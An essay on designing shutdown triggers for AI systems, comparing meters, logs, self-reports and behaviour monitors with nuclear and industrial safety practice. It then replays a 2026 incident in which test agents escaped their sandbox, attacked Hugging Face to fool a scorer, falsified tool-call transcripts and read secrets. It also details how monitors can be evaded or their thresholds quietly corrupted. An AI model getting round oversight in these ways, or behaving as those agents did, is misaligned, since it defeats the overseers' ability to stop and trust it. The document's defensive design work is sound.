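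But the payment may not match the loss. Suppose a policy pays $100,000 if the nearest weather station records a wind speed above 150 kilometres an hour. If a tree destroys the house when the station records 140, the owner gets nothing. If the station records 160 and the house is undamaged, the owner still gets $100,000. Insurers call this basis risk. *A Better Trigger*, an article on insurance indices, distinguishes downside basis risk, where the payout falls short of the loss, from upside basis risk, where it exceeds the loss. These correspond closely to missed trips and false trips, respectively.

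Doherty and Richter (2002), in *Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance*, consider a buyer who can combine an index contract, which pays according to the measured event, with gap insurance, which covers some or all of the difference between that payment and the actual loss. If the index contract has no transaction costs and the index is positively correlated with losses, the buyer always buys some of both. By analogy, an operator might use a meter for the part of the danger it tracks and a behaviour score for the rest.

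Several of the conditions behind this result fail for an AI:

- The weather doesn't respond to an insurance policy, but an AI's own activity produces the reading.
- The correlation between the reading and the harm may be zero, as it is for power use and stolen passwords. A meter then adds nothing.
- Gap insurance pays after somebody has assessed the loss. A shutdown has to come before the harm, when nobody can yet compare the reading with the damage.
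- According to Gatzert and Kellner (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Gap Insurance With Respect to Basis Risk*, earlier research showed the gains from gap insurance in a mean–variance framework, which considers only the average result and how widely results vary. That is a poor guide to a rare catastrophe.

### Direct measurement in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers prefer signals that are relevant to the danger. IEEE 603, an engineering association's standard for reactor safety systems, sets minimum design criteria for the equipment that protects the public in an accident. The 1991 edition, since superseded, required the system's inputs to measure the variable of interest directly "to the extent feasible and practical" (IEEE, 1991).

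The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance illustrates this with a system that must act when coolant stops flowing. Such a system would normally use flow sensors. It could use pump speed instead, but the plant's owner would then have to verify that pump speed is a valid substitute in every event the system has to handle. If a pipe is blocked, for example, the pump may keep turning while little or no coolant flows.

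The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania involved a misleading indirect measure. A relief valve opened correctly to lower the pressure, but then stuck open and let coolant escape. The President's Commission on the accident found that a control room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and they disregarded other signs that it had not.

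The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission, so someone had already recognised the danger but chosen the wrong variable. The operators also had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core, according to the NRC's account of the accident. The NRC later required plants to show the position of these valves in the control room, as recorded in its *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*.

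An AI operator can easily make the same mistake. OpenAI's alert to developers can show that the system registered a block, but not that the agent stopped. To find out whether a shutdown worked, the operator should check that the machines are idle and that data has stopped leaving the network.

In a reactor, the most direct measure is usually the best one, because coolant doesn't respond to being measured, and nobody was manipulating the valve at Three Mile Island. But the most direct evidence of an AI's intentions is often text that the AI itself writes, so a designer who follows the IEEE rule literally may choose the variable that is easiest to manipulate. The NRC's condition on substitutes is more useful because, applied to an AI, it requires a trigger variable to be valid for every event the trigger is meant to catch, including those in which the AI manipulates the reading.

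### Thresholds on training compute

Some proposals for regulating AI use training compute, the number of operations performed to train a model, to decide which models need oversight. A US executive order temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Kimpson and colleagues recount. One A100 chip running at full speed would need about 10,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 chips would need about a year. A shutdown trigger could keep a running total of operations and stop the training when the total reached the threshold.

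Training compute is hard to manipulate in one respect, because a developer can't train a large model without doing the calculations. Barnett and colleagues think a compute threshold is easier to define than a threshold on what a model can do. They rate the technology for compute thresholds as highly ready and the technology for capability thresholds as moderately ready.

Total training compute is harder to measure, because a power meter alone gives only a loose upper bound on hidden computation. A developer might also split the training into several runs that each stay below the threshold, so the total has to include all of the model's runs.

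Training compute is only loosely connected to danger, and the connection weakens as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a sixth each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, far below the threshold. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but a lower threshold would cover more harmless models. Barnett and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods. They hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, but warn that this may not be possible if dangerous work comes to need very little compute.

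A limit on training also does little once a dangerous model exists. Barnett and colleagues point out that governments would then need to control how people run and modify such models. Copying a model's weights takes no training, and a few hours of extra training can change what a model does while adding very little to its total training compute. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while agents were carrying out a test, so a threshold on training compute would not have stopped it.

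On this evidence, training compute is better for deciding which models to examine closely than for deciding when to shut one down. A model far above the compute threshold probably deserves careful testing, but one below it may still be dangerous.

### Physical limits and monitors that assess meaning

A cap on outgoing data limits a highly capable AI as strictly as a less capable one, so the operator can install a new model without remeasuring how much data the cap lets through. A monitor's catch rate, however, can fall sharply from one model to the next, as it did for sandbagging between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An inspector who distrusts the operator can also check a data meter more easily than a language model's judgement.

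An agent can delete a hospital's records with one short command, which takes hardly any power or data. Physical limits also become outdated as better methods, such as stronger compression of stolen weights, reduce the resources a dangerous activity needs.

A monitor that assesses what an agent's actions mean can recognise a command that deletes records. It is also the natural choice for guarding against drift. Employers have a similar reason to use judgement. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* observes that objective measures are seldom perfect, and that a manager's assessment can reduce the distortions they cause.

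That study also found that a firm may become unable to use subjective bonuses if its objective measures are too good. Such bonuses depend on an unwritten promise, and a firm that can manage well without them loses little by breaking it. A shutdown trigger does not depend on such a promise, so having an accurate meter is no reason to give up a behaviour score.

A more serious objection to these monitors is that they may fail most often in the most dangerous cases. The agent that most needs stopping may also be the best at misleading the monitor, which is often another AI model. An operator can reduce this problem by letting the monitor see the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, though this doesn't help against sandbagging, where the agent deliberately underperforms.

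The choice of trigger should depend mainly on whether the harmful act requires a minimum amount of some physical resource. Stealing a large model or training a new one does, so a physical limit should be the first safeguard against either. A meter is close to useless against leaking a password or deleting records, because these acts have no such minimum. For them, the operator has to rely on logs and behaviour scores despite their weaknesses, and should also limit the agent's permissions.

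### The six variables compared

The table assumes an honest operator and an AI without administrator access. It rates manipulation as cheap, moderate or expensive for the AI. The manipulation and relevance ratings both apply to the danger in the second column. They are judgements based on the evidence for each variable, and a designer with better measurements should replace them.

| Variable | Danger it suits best | Relevance | Manipulation | Danger it would probably miss |
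|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered power | A long, secret training run | High with a detailed trace, low with only an energy total | Moderate to expensive with a trace, cheap with only a total | An attack on a hospital's software |
| Egress (volume) | Theft of a large model's weights | High if normal traffic is small | Expensive under a tight limit, cheap under a loose one | A leaked password |
| Hardware counters | Secret training on rented chips | High | Moderate, or cheap if the AI gains administrator access | Harmful text from a model that is allowed to run |
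| Logs | Unauthorised deletion of records | High if the log covers the action | Moderate if another system keeps the log, cheap if the AI writes it | Harm done through a tool that keeps no log |
| Self-reports | A broken instruction that the AI has noticed | High while the AI has no reason to lie | Cheap | Deliberate sabotage |
| Behaviour scores | An agent exceeding its authority | High | Moderate if the monitor sees actions, cheap if it reads only reasoning | Deliberate failure on a test of dangerous skills |

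## Setting thresholds and combining several variables

A threshold causes false trips if it is below the highest reading recorded during permitted work. Those recordings don't show how high the reading can go before harm is done, so the designer has to work out that limit by analyzing the danger. For reactors, IAEA's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) requires a trip early enough for the protective action to take effect before the reading reaches that limit, with an allowance for measurement error and drift.

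Suppose a trigger counts the data that leaves a network each day, and the smallest useful copy of the model's weights is 10 GB. The connection carries at most 0.1 GB a second and takes 20 seconds to cut, so up to 2 GB more could leave after the trigger fires. The threshold can be no higher than 8 GB, or 7.6 GB if the meter might read 5% low. If permitted work sometimes sends 9 GB a day, no threshold can allow that work and still stop a full copy from leaving, so the operator has to reduce normal traffic or measure something else.

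### Learning from permitted work alone

The pattern of a chip's supply current has no physical limit of this kind, so its threshold depends entirely on recordings. The verifier can record permitted work and flag whatever departs from it, which requires no examples of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart discussed this approach, and Kimpson later tested it on one NVIDIA H200.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current with a probe clamped to the chip's supply. The permitted work consisted of generating text with a small language model, reading prompts, and sitting idle. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of the current's pattern. He then fitted an isolation forest to the permitted windows. This model repeatedly splits the windows at random. Unusual windows tend to be separated from the rest after fewer splits, which gives them higher scores.

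The threshold was the score that only 5% of windows exceeded in a second set of permitted recordings, about 28 minutes long. The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of the last five were above the threshold. If each window had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, at least three in five would be flagged about 0.1% of the time. But neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds, so a single disturbance can flag several of them, and the rule reduces false alarms less than this calculation suggests.

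On the test day, the recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, hidden in ordinary text generation. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It still caught every episode when Kimpson changed the 5% to values from 1% to 10%, or varied the alarm rule from two windows in three to five in five. A classifier trained on labelled examples of training also caught all 188, but it raised three false alarms in half an hour of text generation.

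An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work differs from the recordings of permitted work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared jobs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. A trigger that stopped the chip at every alarm would also stop harmless jobs that someone forgot to declare.

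### False alarms across a thousand chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours may be tolerable for one chip. For 1,000 chips with a monitor each, the same rate gives

1,000 / 8.8 ≈ 114 alarms an hour

or one every 32 seconds. Nobody could investigate that many, and an automatic trigger would keep interrupting the data centre's work. IAEA also warns that false trips erode operators' confidence in their equipment, so that they may later disregard a valid signal.

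The figure of 114 alarms an hour across 1,000 chips is based on one alarm in 8.8 hours. If alarms occur independently, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 630 an hour. The alarm came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarm during text generation, but this lasted less than half an hour, so Kimpson could rule out only rates above 6.3 an hour per chip. The test day included no permitted prompt reading.

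An operator could get a much better estimate quite easily. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 chips would raise less than one false alarm a day, it would need about 72,000 chip-hours of permitted work without an alarm, which those chips would supply in three days.

A large training run occupies many chips, so the operator could also require alarms from, say, 50 chips at once. Unrelated false alarms would rarely coincide, although a software update could set off all the monitors together. Using one meter for the whole building avoids multiplying false alarms by the number of chips. At the 0.1% daily rate in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, that meter would give a false alarm about once in three years, or more often if harmless work had a rhythm like training.

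### Loud and silent failures

The reference in Kimpson's test had two parts: recordings from which the model learned what is normal, and recordings used to set the threshold. He removed recordings of permitted work from one or both parts, or added recordings of training, to see how the monitor would fail. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work, so the verifier can tell something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work.

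| Fault in the reference | Effect on the monitor | Kind of failure | Would a positive control expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time and prompt reading missing from both parts | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud | The alarms already do |
| Idle time missing from the part that teaches the model, but present in the part that sets the threshold | Misses all 188 episodes | Silent | Yes, it flags only 0.17% of undisguised training |
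| Training makes up 5% of the part that sets the threshold | Misses the hardest disguise completely | Silent | Not if the control is undisguised training, which it still flags over 99% of the time |
| Full training makes up 7% of the part that teaches the model | Misses a new run of full training completely | Silent | Yes, if the control is full training, but not if it is low-rank training |

The second fault could easily happen by accident. The model was trained without data from idle chips, so it gives idle windows high scores. Those windows help set the threshold, which rises from 0.569 to 0.786 to let them through, and hidden training then passes too. The monitor appears to work well because it raises no false alarms.

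Deliberately corrupting the threshold takes very little training. The threshold is set at the top 5% of scores, so once training makes up about 5% of the windows, the threshold is among the training scores. In Kimpson's test, 18 windows, or 90 seconds of recording, were enough. The monitor would then still pass a verifier's test that used ordinary training, so a positive control has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden activity it stands for.

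Even with the complete reference, the margin was narrow. The hardest disguise never scored below 0.658, and the threshold was 0.629, but resampling the short recordings raised the threshold to as much as 0.641. None of the disguises was designed to defeat this monitor, and one that was might well score lower.

Kimpson advises the verifier to witness the recording as it is made, so that nobody can train a model during it, and to test the monitor with both attacks and fresh recordings of permitted work. When the AI is the suspected adversary, witnessing means checking what runs on the chip.

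### Stopping on either signal or on both

A second variable can detect some of the cases the first one misses. The table combines the behaviour score and the power meter from the invented break-even case. Their errors are assumed to be independent, and the false-trip rates are 1% for the score and 3% for the meter.

| The trigger trips on | Caught without manipulation | Caught when the AI manipulates both | False trips per 1,000 harmless runs |
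|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 95% | 20% | 10 |
| The meter alone | 60% | 55% | 30 |
| Either signal | 98% | 64% | 40 |
| Both signals together | 57% | 11% | 0.3 |

A dangerous run escapes a trigger that trips on either signal only if both signals miss it, so the two missed-trip rates multiply: 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. If the trigger requires both signals, the catch rates multiply instead: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Requiring both nearly eliminates false trips but catches fewer dangerous runs than either variable alone.

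Whether to add the meter to the score depends on what a false trip costs. Suppose again that one run in 1,000 is dangerous and a missed trip costs $10 million. If the AI never manipulates the readings, adding the meter catches only 3 more of every 100 dangerous runs, and tripping on either signal is worthwhile only if a false trip costs less than about $10,000. If the AI always manipulates the readings, adding the meter catches 44 more, and the limit rises to about $148,000.

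### Failures with a common cause

These figures are too optimistic if the same event can defeat both variables. Dung and Mai (2025) give an extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

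A power cut can disable both the meter and the computer that calculates the behaviour score. A network fault can block both readings, and one administrator's password may give the AI access to both. If the AI obtained such a password in one dangerous run out of ten and silenced both signals, a trigger that trips on either signal would miss 11.8% of dangerous runs instead of 2%. False trips can also share a cause. If a software update pushed both readings past their thresholds in one harmless run out of 200, a trigger that needs both signals would have about 5 false trips per 1,000 runs instead of 0.3.

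In nuclear plants, common causes account for almost all the expected failures of automatic shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* used records from 1984 to 1995 to estimate that the system in one reactor design would fail about twice in 100,000 demands. Common causes contributed about 95% of that. The largest contributor was the possibility that two circuit cards, one in each half of the system, would fail together. In 1989, maintenance disabled both cards at one plant, although the reactor was already shut down. For reactors from another manufacturer, the laboratory's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* put the share at about 99%.

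A manual trip reduced the Westinghouse failure probability by about 75%, mainly because its signal bypassed those cards. The operator of an AI system can copy this by wiring an emergency stop directly to the circuit breaker, so that its signal doesn't pass through the software that runs the automatic trigger.

Safeguards can fail together, as they did in December 2005 at Buncefield, an oil depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank had a gauge for staff to watch and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling automatically, according to the British regulators' account, COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. The Independent reported that the gauge appeared to have jammed at about 3 a.m. with the tank two-thirds full, while petrol kept flowing in. The alarms relied on the same gauge, and the switch was in the wrong position, according to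 a cause map from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Guidance on process plant control systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends guarding against failures with a common cause by using different technologies (such as relief valves), separate utilities, separate maintenance and testing, and physical distance. Buying from two suppliers may not be enough, because the IAEA warns that different manufacturers may use the same processor or operating system. Two behaviour monitors from different companies could likewise run on the same language model, and the same text could then make both give a wrong reading.

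### Keeping protection apart from control

A chemical plant usually has one system that controls the process and another that shuts it down in an emergency. The 61508 Association (2017), which issues guidance on industrial safety standards, gives reducing common-cause failures as the first reason for separating them. If one computer did both jobs, the fault that caused the emergency could also prevent the shutdown.

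In a data centre, the control system is the software that assigns jobs to chips, moves data and manages permissions. AI agents increasingly help to run this software, so they could influence a trigger that runs on it or takes readings from it. The trigger therefore needs its own sensors, computer, power supply and administrator accounts. The IAEA also says that when control and protection systems both command the same device, the protection system's command must take priority. In a data centre, this means a job scheduler should have no way to switch a machine back on after the trigger has shut it down.

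Staff still need to see the trigger's readings, and a one-way link can send these out without letting anything back in. In the reactor guide's example, the protected side has only a transmitter and the other side has only a receiver. NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) also accepts a one-way hardware device as a way to prevent unauthorised electronic access. The AI could still read the values on the far side, so the operator should also restrict access to them.

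### Voting among sensors

Reactors often use several sensors and shut down only when enough of them agree, to balance missed shutdowns against false ones. Suppose three independent meters measure the same thing, and each misses 5% of dangerous conditions and responds to 2% of harmless ones.

| The trigger trips when | Missed trips | False trips | Readings the AI must keep safe |
|---|---|---|---|
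| Any one meter responds | 0.01% | 5.9% | All three |
| Two of the three respond | 0.7% | 0.1% | Two |
| All three respond | 14.3% | Less than 0.001% | One |

The two-of-three rule makes both kinds of error less common than with one meter. But voting among identical meters protects only against broken or falsified meters. If the AI disguises its work in a way that draws less power, all three meters will correctly show the drop.

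Voting among different variables can make disguise harder, because the AI may have to change its activity in several ways at once. Suppose that keeping the behaviour score within its limit would delay the AI's work by 1 day, keeping the power reading within its limit by 5 days, and keeping the volume of outgoing data within its limit by 20 days, and that these delays add up. To avoid shutdown, the AI would lose 26 days if any one variable could trip the trigger, 6 days if two had to agree, and 1 day if all three did. These figures would be lower if a single disguise worked on two of the variables.

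The effect on deliberate false trips is the reverse. If any one variable can trip the trigger, the AI needs to push up only the easiest reading. A two-of-three vote forces it to push up two, which makes it somewhat harder to wear out the operator's patience with false trips.

### When a sensor goes silent

A missing reading shouldn't count as a safe one. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* explains that high-level switches in fuel tanks normally keep the alarm circuit energised while the level is safe, so a loss of power has the same effect as a dangerous level. A shutdown trigger can work the same way, with a watchdog timer that opens the breaker if the sensor's regular signal stops for too long.

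If a lost signal triggers a shutdown, an AI that cuts the sensor's cable causes a shutdown instead of avoiding one. The signal needs the same protection against forgery as a chip's signed readings, and it must carry a plausible value. The gauge at Buncefield kept reporting a level after it had jammed, so a watchdog that checked only for a signal would not have detected the fault. A power reading that never changes while a chip moves from one job to another should also count as a lost signal.

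Ordinary faults will cause some of these stops. If each of 1,000 meters failed to report once a year, there would be nearly three stops a day. The operator can reduce the disruption by stopping only the machines that the failed meter covers. If three meters cover the same machines and two votes trip the trigger, the operator can also count a missing reading as a vote to trip. A single broken meter then won't cause a stop, and an AI that silences a meter will make the trigger more sensitive.

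The stopped state has to be safe. The IAEA requires that when a system fails, it enters a predetermined condition that someone has shown to be acceptable. If an AI system schedules a hospital's operations, reaching that condition might include giving staff the latest schedule before the machines lose power.

### Weaker responses to weaker signals

The operator can respond to a doubtful signal by pausing the run, instead of ignoring the signal or shutting everything down. In the example with the score and the meter, either signal could pause the run, and both together could stop it permanently. The pause would apply to 98% of dangerous runs, or 64% under manipulation, and to 40 harmless runs in 1,000. Checking those 40 at ten minutes each would take staff just under seven hours.

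The pause has to last until someone has checked the run. If it ended automatically after ten minutes, only the runs that set off both signals would stay stopped. That would cover 57% of dangerous runs, or 11% under manipulation. The IAEA advises designing new reactors so that operators need take no action during the first 30 minutes of an accident. OpenAI's staff also have 30 minutes to assess a severe alert, but the activity may continue during that time. Pausing the activity first would give them the same time to think without letting the harm grow.

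A weaker response has to match the danger. Slowing an agent down does little to stop it sending a password, so the trigger could block outgoing messages or hold every irreversible action while the agent continues its other work. The agent may also learn where the threshold is from small, harmless interruptions, so a mild response should not reveal which reading caused it.

Once a trip has begun, it should continue even if the reading falls. Reactor protection systems work this way, and an operator must act deliberately to return the equipment to normal. Kimpson's monitor ends an alarm after five normal windows in a row, which is reasonable for measuring its performance. But if a shutdown trigger restarted the AI on the same rule, the AI could alternate between short bursts of forbidden work and a few seconds of normal activity.

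### Who may change a threshold, and when

The IAEA singles out access to trip settings as a particular concern and suggests locked enclosures with door alarms. HSE tells its inspectors to look for controlled access to software functions and for regular tests that reveal hidden faults. For a shutdown trigger, the governed system should not have permission to edit the threshold, the reference or the program that calculates the threshold from it. It also shouldn't write the analysis that persuades people to change them.

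Raising a threshold should be harder than lowering it. An engineer who sees a new threat may need to lower it immediately, and the worst result is probably some false trips. Raising it can wait for the verifier's approval and a new set of positive controls. Temporary exceptions, such as a higher data limit during a planned backup, should expire automatically. Reactor designers similarly require a return to the stricter setting once conditions no longer justify the looser one.

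The operator needs to set the threshold again after installing or recalibrating a sensor, and whenever permitted work changes, for example with a new model, a different type of chip or software that uses the chip differently. Kimpson found that a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29% of text-generation windows from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same recording. The verifier should therefore record on several days. His full reference remained stable for text generation over five days, but nobody has tested a full reference over months.

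If a new reference gives a higher threshold, the verifier should find out which recordings raised it, because two of Kimpson's silent failures happened after the wrong windows had raised the threshold. The verifier can also run the old and new thresholds side by side for a while and examine the activity that only the old one flags.

The verifier should repeat the positive controls after each change and at regular intervals in between. Idaho National Laboratory found that staff discovered most faults in the Combustion Engineering systems through tests or routine tours, and only two when a reactor needed to trip. If the trigger catches 59 independent controls in a row, the verifier can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such activity. If the trigger misses a control that it used to catch, the operator should treat it as out of service until someone has found the reason. But testing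 can leave a trigger disabled. Staff test some fuel-tank switches by raising a lever, and HSE stresses that they must return it to the correct position afterwards.

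## Checking the choice against the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Replaying a documented incident tests a trigger against events nobody planned, which positive controls can't do because they cover only dangers the operator has thought of. The designer applies each trigger, with its threshold already set, to the incident's timeline and works out when it would have tripped. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is suitable for this because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed timelines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* also lets readers play back 17,613 logged actions.

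A trip helps only if the stop takes effect before the harm:

margin = (time of harm − time of trip) − time taken to stop the system

If the margin is negative, the trigger fired too late.

### From message board to breach

The agents in this incident worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software from a package server, Artifactory, which had an internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training left a note on the server on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems that month, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how much the problems mattered.

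The breach grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They attacked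 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the answers but believed the scorer would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:28 | Agents create an administrator account on the package server |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep, and staff let the run continue |
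| 4 July | The package server fails under the agents' activity |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 9 July, at night | OpenAI's network controls refuse an agent's connection, and it finds another way out |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
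| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool reports unusual activity involving identity services at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the runs |

The replay below counts the disclosure at 04:38 on 11 July as the start of the breach.

### The warnings before the breach

A port sweep is a search for machines and services that accept connections. Responders traced the 27 June sweep to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A trigger connected to the port-sweep alert would have stopped the run about two weeks before the breach.

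That might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that started on or after 7 July. But an investigation might have uncovered the administrator access that agents had gained the evening before, which staff found only after the outage. The trigger would also have needed to trip only when agents swept beyond their assigned targets, because agents in a hacking test may have good reason to sweep the targets they were given.

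After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI took the package server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and they soon had a new message board. An automatic shutdown on 4 July would probably have ended the same way, because staff restarted the tests before they understood what the agents had been doing. A trigger on the number of requests to the server might have tripped before the outage, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to say when.

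On the night of 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls refused the connection but left the agent running, and it then got out through the package server. A trigger that stopped the agent when a connection was refused would have tripped roughly a day before the breach. But harmless software also tries to contact the internet. If 20,000 agents were running and one in 1,000 made a harmless attempt each day, the trigger would trip 20 times a day. That rate is tolerable if each trip stops only one agent, but not if it stops the whole test.

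### Hugging Face's detection and OpenAI's later alert

Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security telemetry, and it exposed the intrusion by correlating several signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the company contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it. Even so, the agents had been running commands on its servers since Saturday afternoon, and the company didn't lock them out until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

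One advantage of a victim's sensors is that the AI's operator does not control them. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. The agents kept running at OpenAI and spent part of the following week breaking into OpenAI's network.

One event during the attack suggests what a partial shutdown would have achieved. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, but do not know why. The attack slowed a great deal, yet the remaining agents downloaded a 731 MB file of private test data later that day and copied Hugging Face source code soon after midnight. A trigger that stops only some copies may therefore leave enough running to continue the attack.

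OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after the lockout, too late to protect Hugging Face. It could still have protected OpenAI's secrets, which the agents read 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert. Staff began to stop the runs 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert, which was 2 hours 54 minutes too late. An automatic stop that took one minute would have finished 2 hours 39 minutes before the agents read the secrets. However, the alert concerned the package server's identity roles, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later, so a trigger that acted at once would have had to stop everything that could reach the server.

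### When each variable would have tripped

Neither company has published power readings, hardware counters or daily traffic totals for the incident. The answers in the table are therefore inferences from the timeline, except for the last, which is OpenAI's own claim.

| Trigger variable | Trip before the breach? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Metered power | Probably not | The attack drew no more power than the approved tests |
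| Volume of outgoing data, with a limit of 7.6 GB a day | Probably not | The agents sent out only small amounts |
| Destinations, checked at the package server's outside connection | Probably, on 26 May at 18:24 and again on 8 July at 00:06 | The permitted list contains only sources of software |
| Hardware counters | Probably not | Planning an attack uses the same kind of computation as a permitted task |
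| Log of new administrator accounts | Probably, on 26 June at 20:28 | A copy of each entry leaves the server before agents can edit it |
| Self-reports | Unclear | Somebody would have had to ask the agents |
| Behaviour score from a reasoning monitor | Yes, before 04:38 on 10 July | The monitor covers these tests and works as well as it did in hindsight |

Power use would probably have looked normal because OpenAI had approved tests with tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. If there were 20,000 agents, the ones on the message board made up 6% of them. Even a detailed trace of the electrical current would have shown only inference, which OpenAI had approved.

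The 731 MB file came into OpenAI's environment, so a meter for outgoing data there would not have counted it. A meter that counted both directions would have recorded less than a tenth of the 7.6 GB limit worked out earlier for a 10 GB copy of a model's weights. A limit of 100 MB a day on that meter would have been low enough for the file to exceed, but ordinary software downloads could easily exceed it too. A meter at Hugging Face would have counted the file as outgoing data, but a company that distributes AI models sends out many files of that size.

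The destinations of network traffic would have been a better variable if the sensor had been in the right place. A sensor at the edge of the sandbox would have recorded only traffic to the package server, which OpenAI allowed. A sensor at the package server's connection to the internet could have recorded the visit to a public bug tracker on 8 July, three days before the breach. But Hugging Face might have been on the list of permitted destinations, because developers download models and software from it. In that case, the trigger would have worked only if the agents had first visited a site that wasn't on the list.

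Among the triggers that need no knowledge of web addresses, the one based on the log of administrator accounts would have tripped earliest, more than 14 days before the breach. Few unapproved accounts are harmless, so false trips should be rare. But this log is easy to choose after reading how the agents broke in, and a designer who had never heard of the incident might have picked one that recorded nothing unusual.

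Self-reports are the hardest trigger to test against this incident. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, so a direct question might have produced an honest answer. But OpenAI describes one agent that paused over running unauthorised code until another agent posted permission, and then went ahead, so its answer could have changed within minutes. Agents that were trying to fool a scorer might also have lied if they thought the answer affected their score.

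### Falsified transcripts and stolen credentials

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the record shows a harmless command followed by an output that the command could not have produced. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive.

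Both statements can be true if the monitors' logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain how the two are related. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and their agreement with OpenAI did not include checking its claims. Until OpenAI explains the difference, a designer should assume agents with similar access could falsify the tool calls a trigger reads.

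All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, and the transcripts still showed the preparation for them. The investigators can't rule out subtler cases. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of the material, and found that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about.

The agents worked on falsifying the record of their actions because they thought a transcript would decide their score. A shutdown trigger based on transcripts would give them a similar reason to falsify it. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. So in this incident the reasoning was probably more reliable than the record of actions, but a model that knew its reasoning was monitored might behave differently.

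The secrets that agents read on 19 July included sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The agents read them too late to suppress that day's alert, and OpenAI does not report that the agents used them. If the agents had obtained the credentials earlier, the replay's assumption that the tool's alerts were independent of the agents would no longer hold. A trigger's credentials should be in a store that the governed system cannot reach even after it takes over the machines it works on.

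### OpenAI's claim about its present monitor

OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on these tests. The company says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the page.

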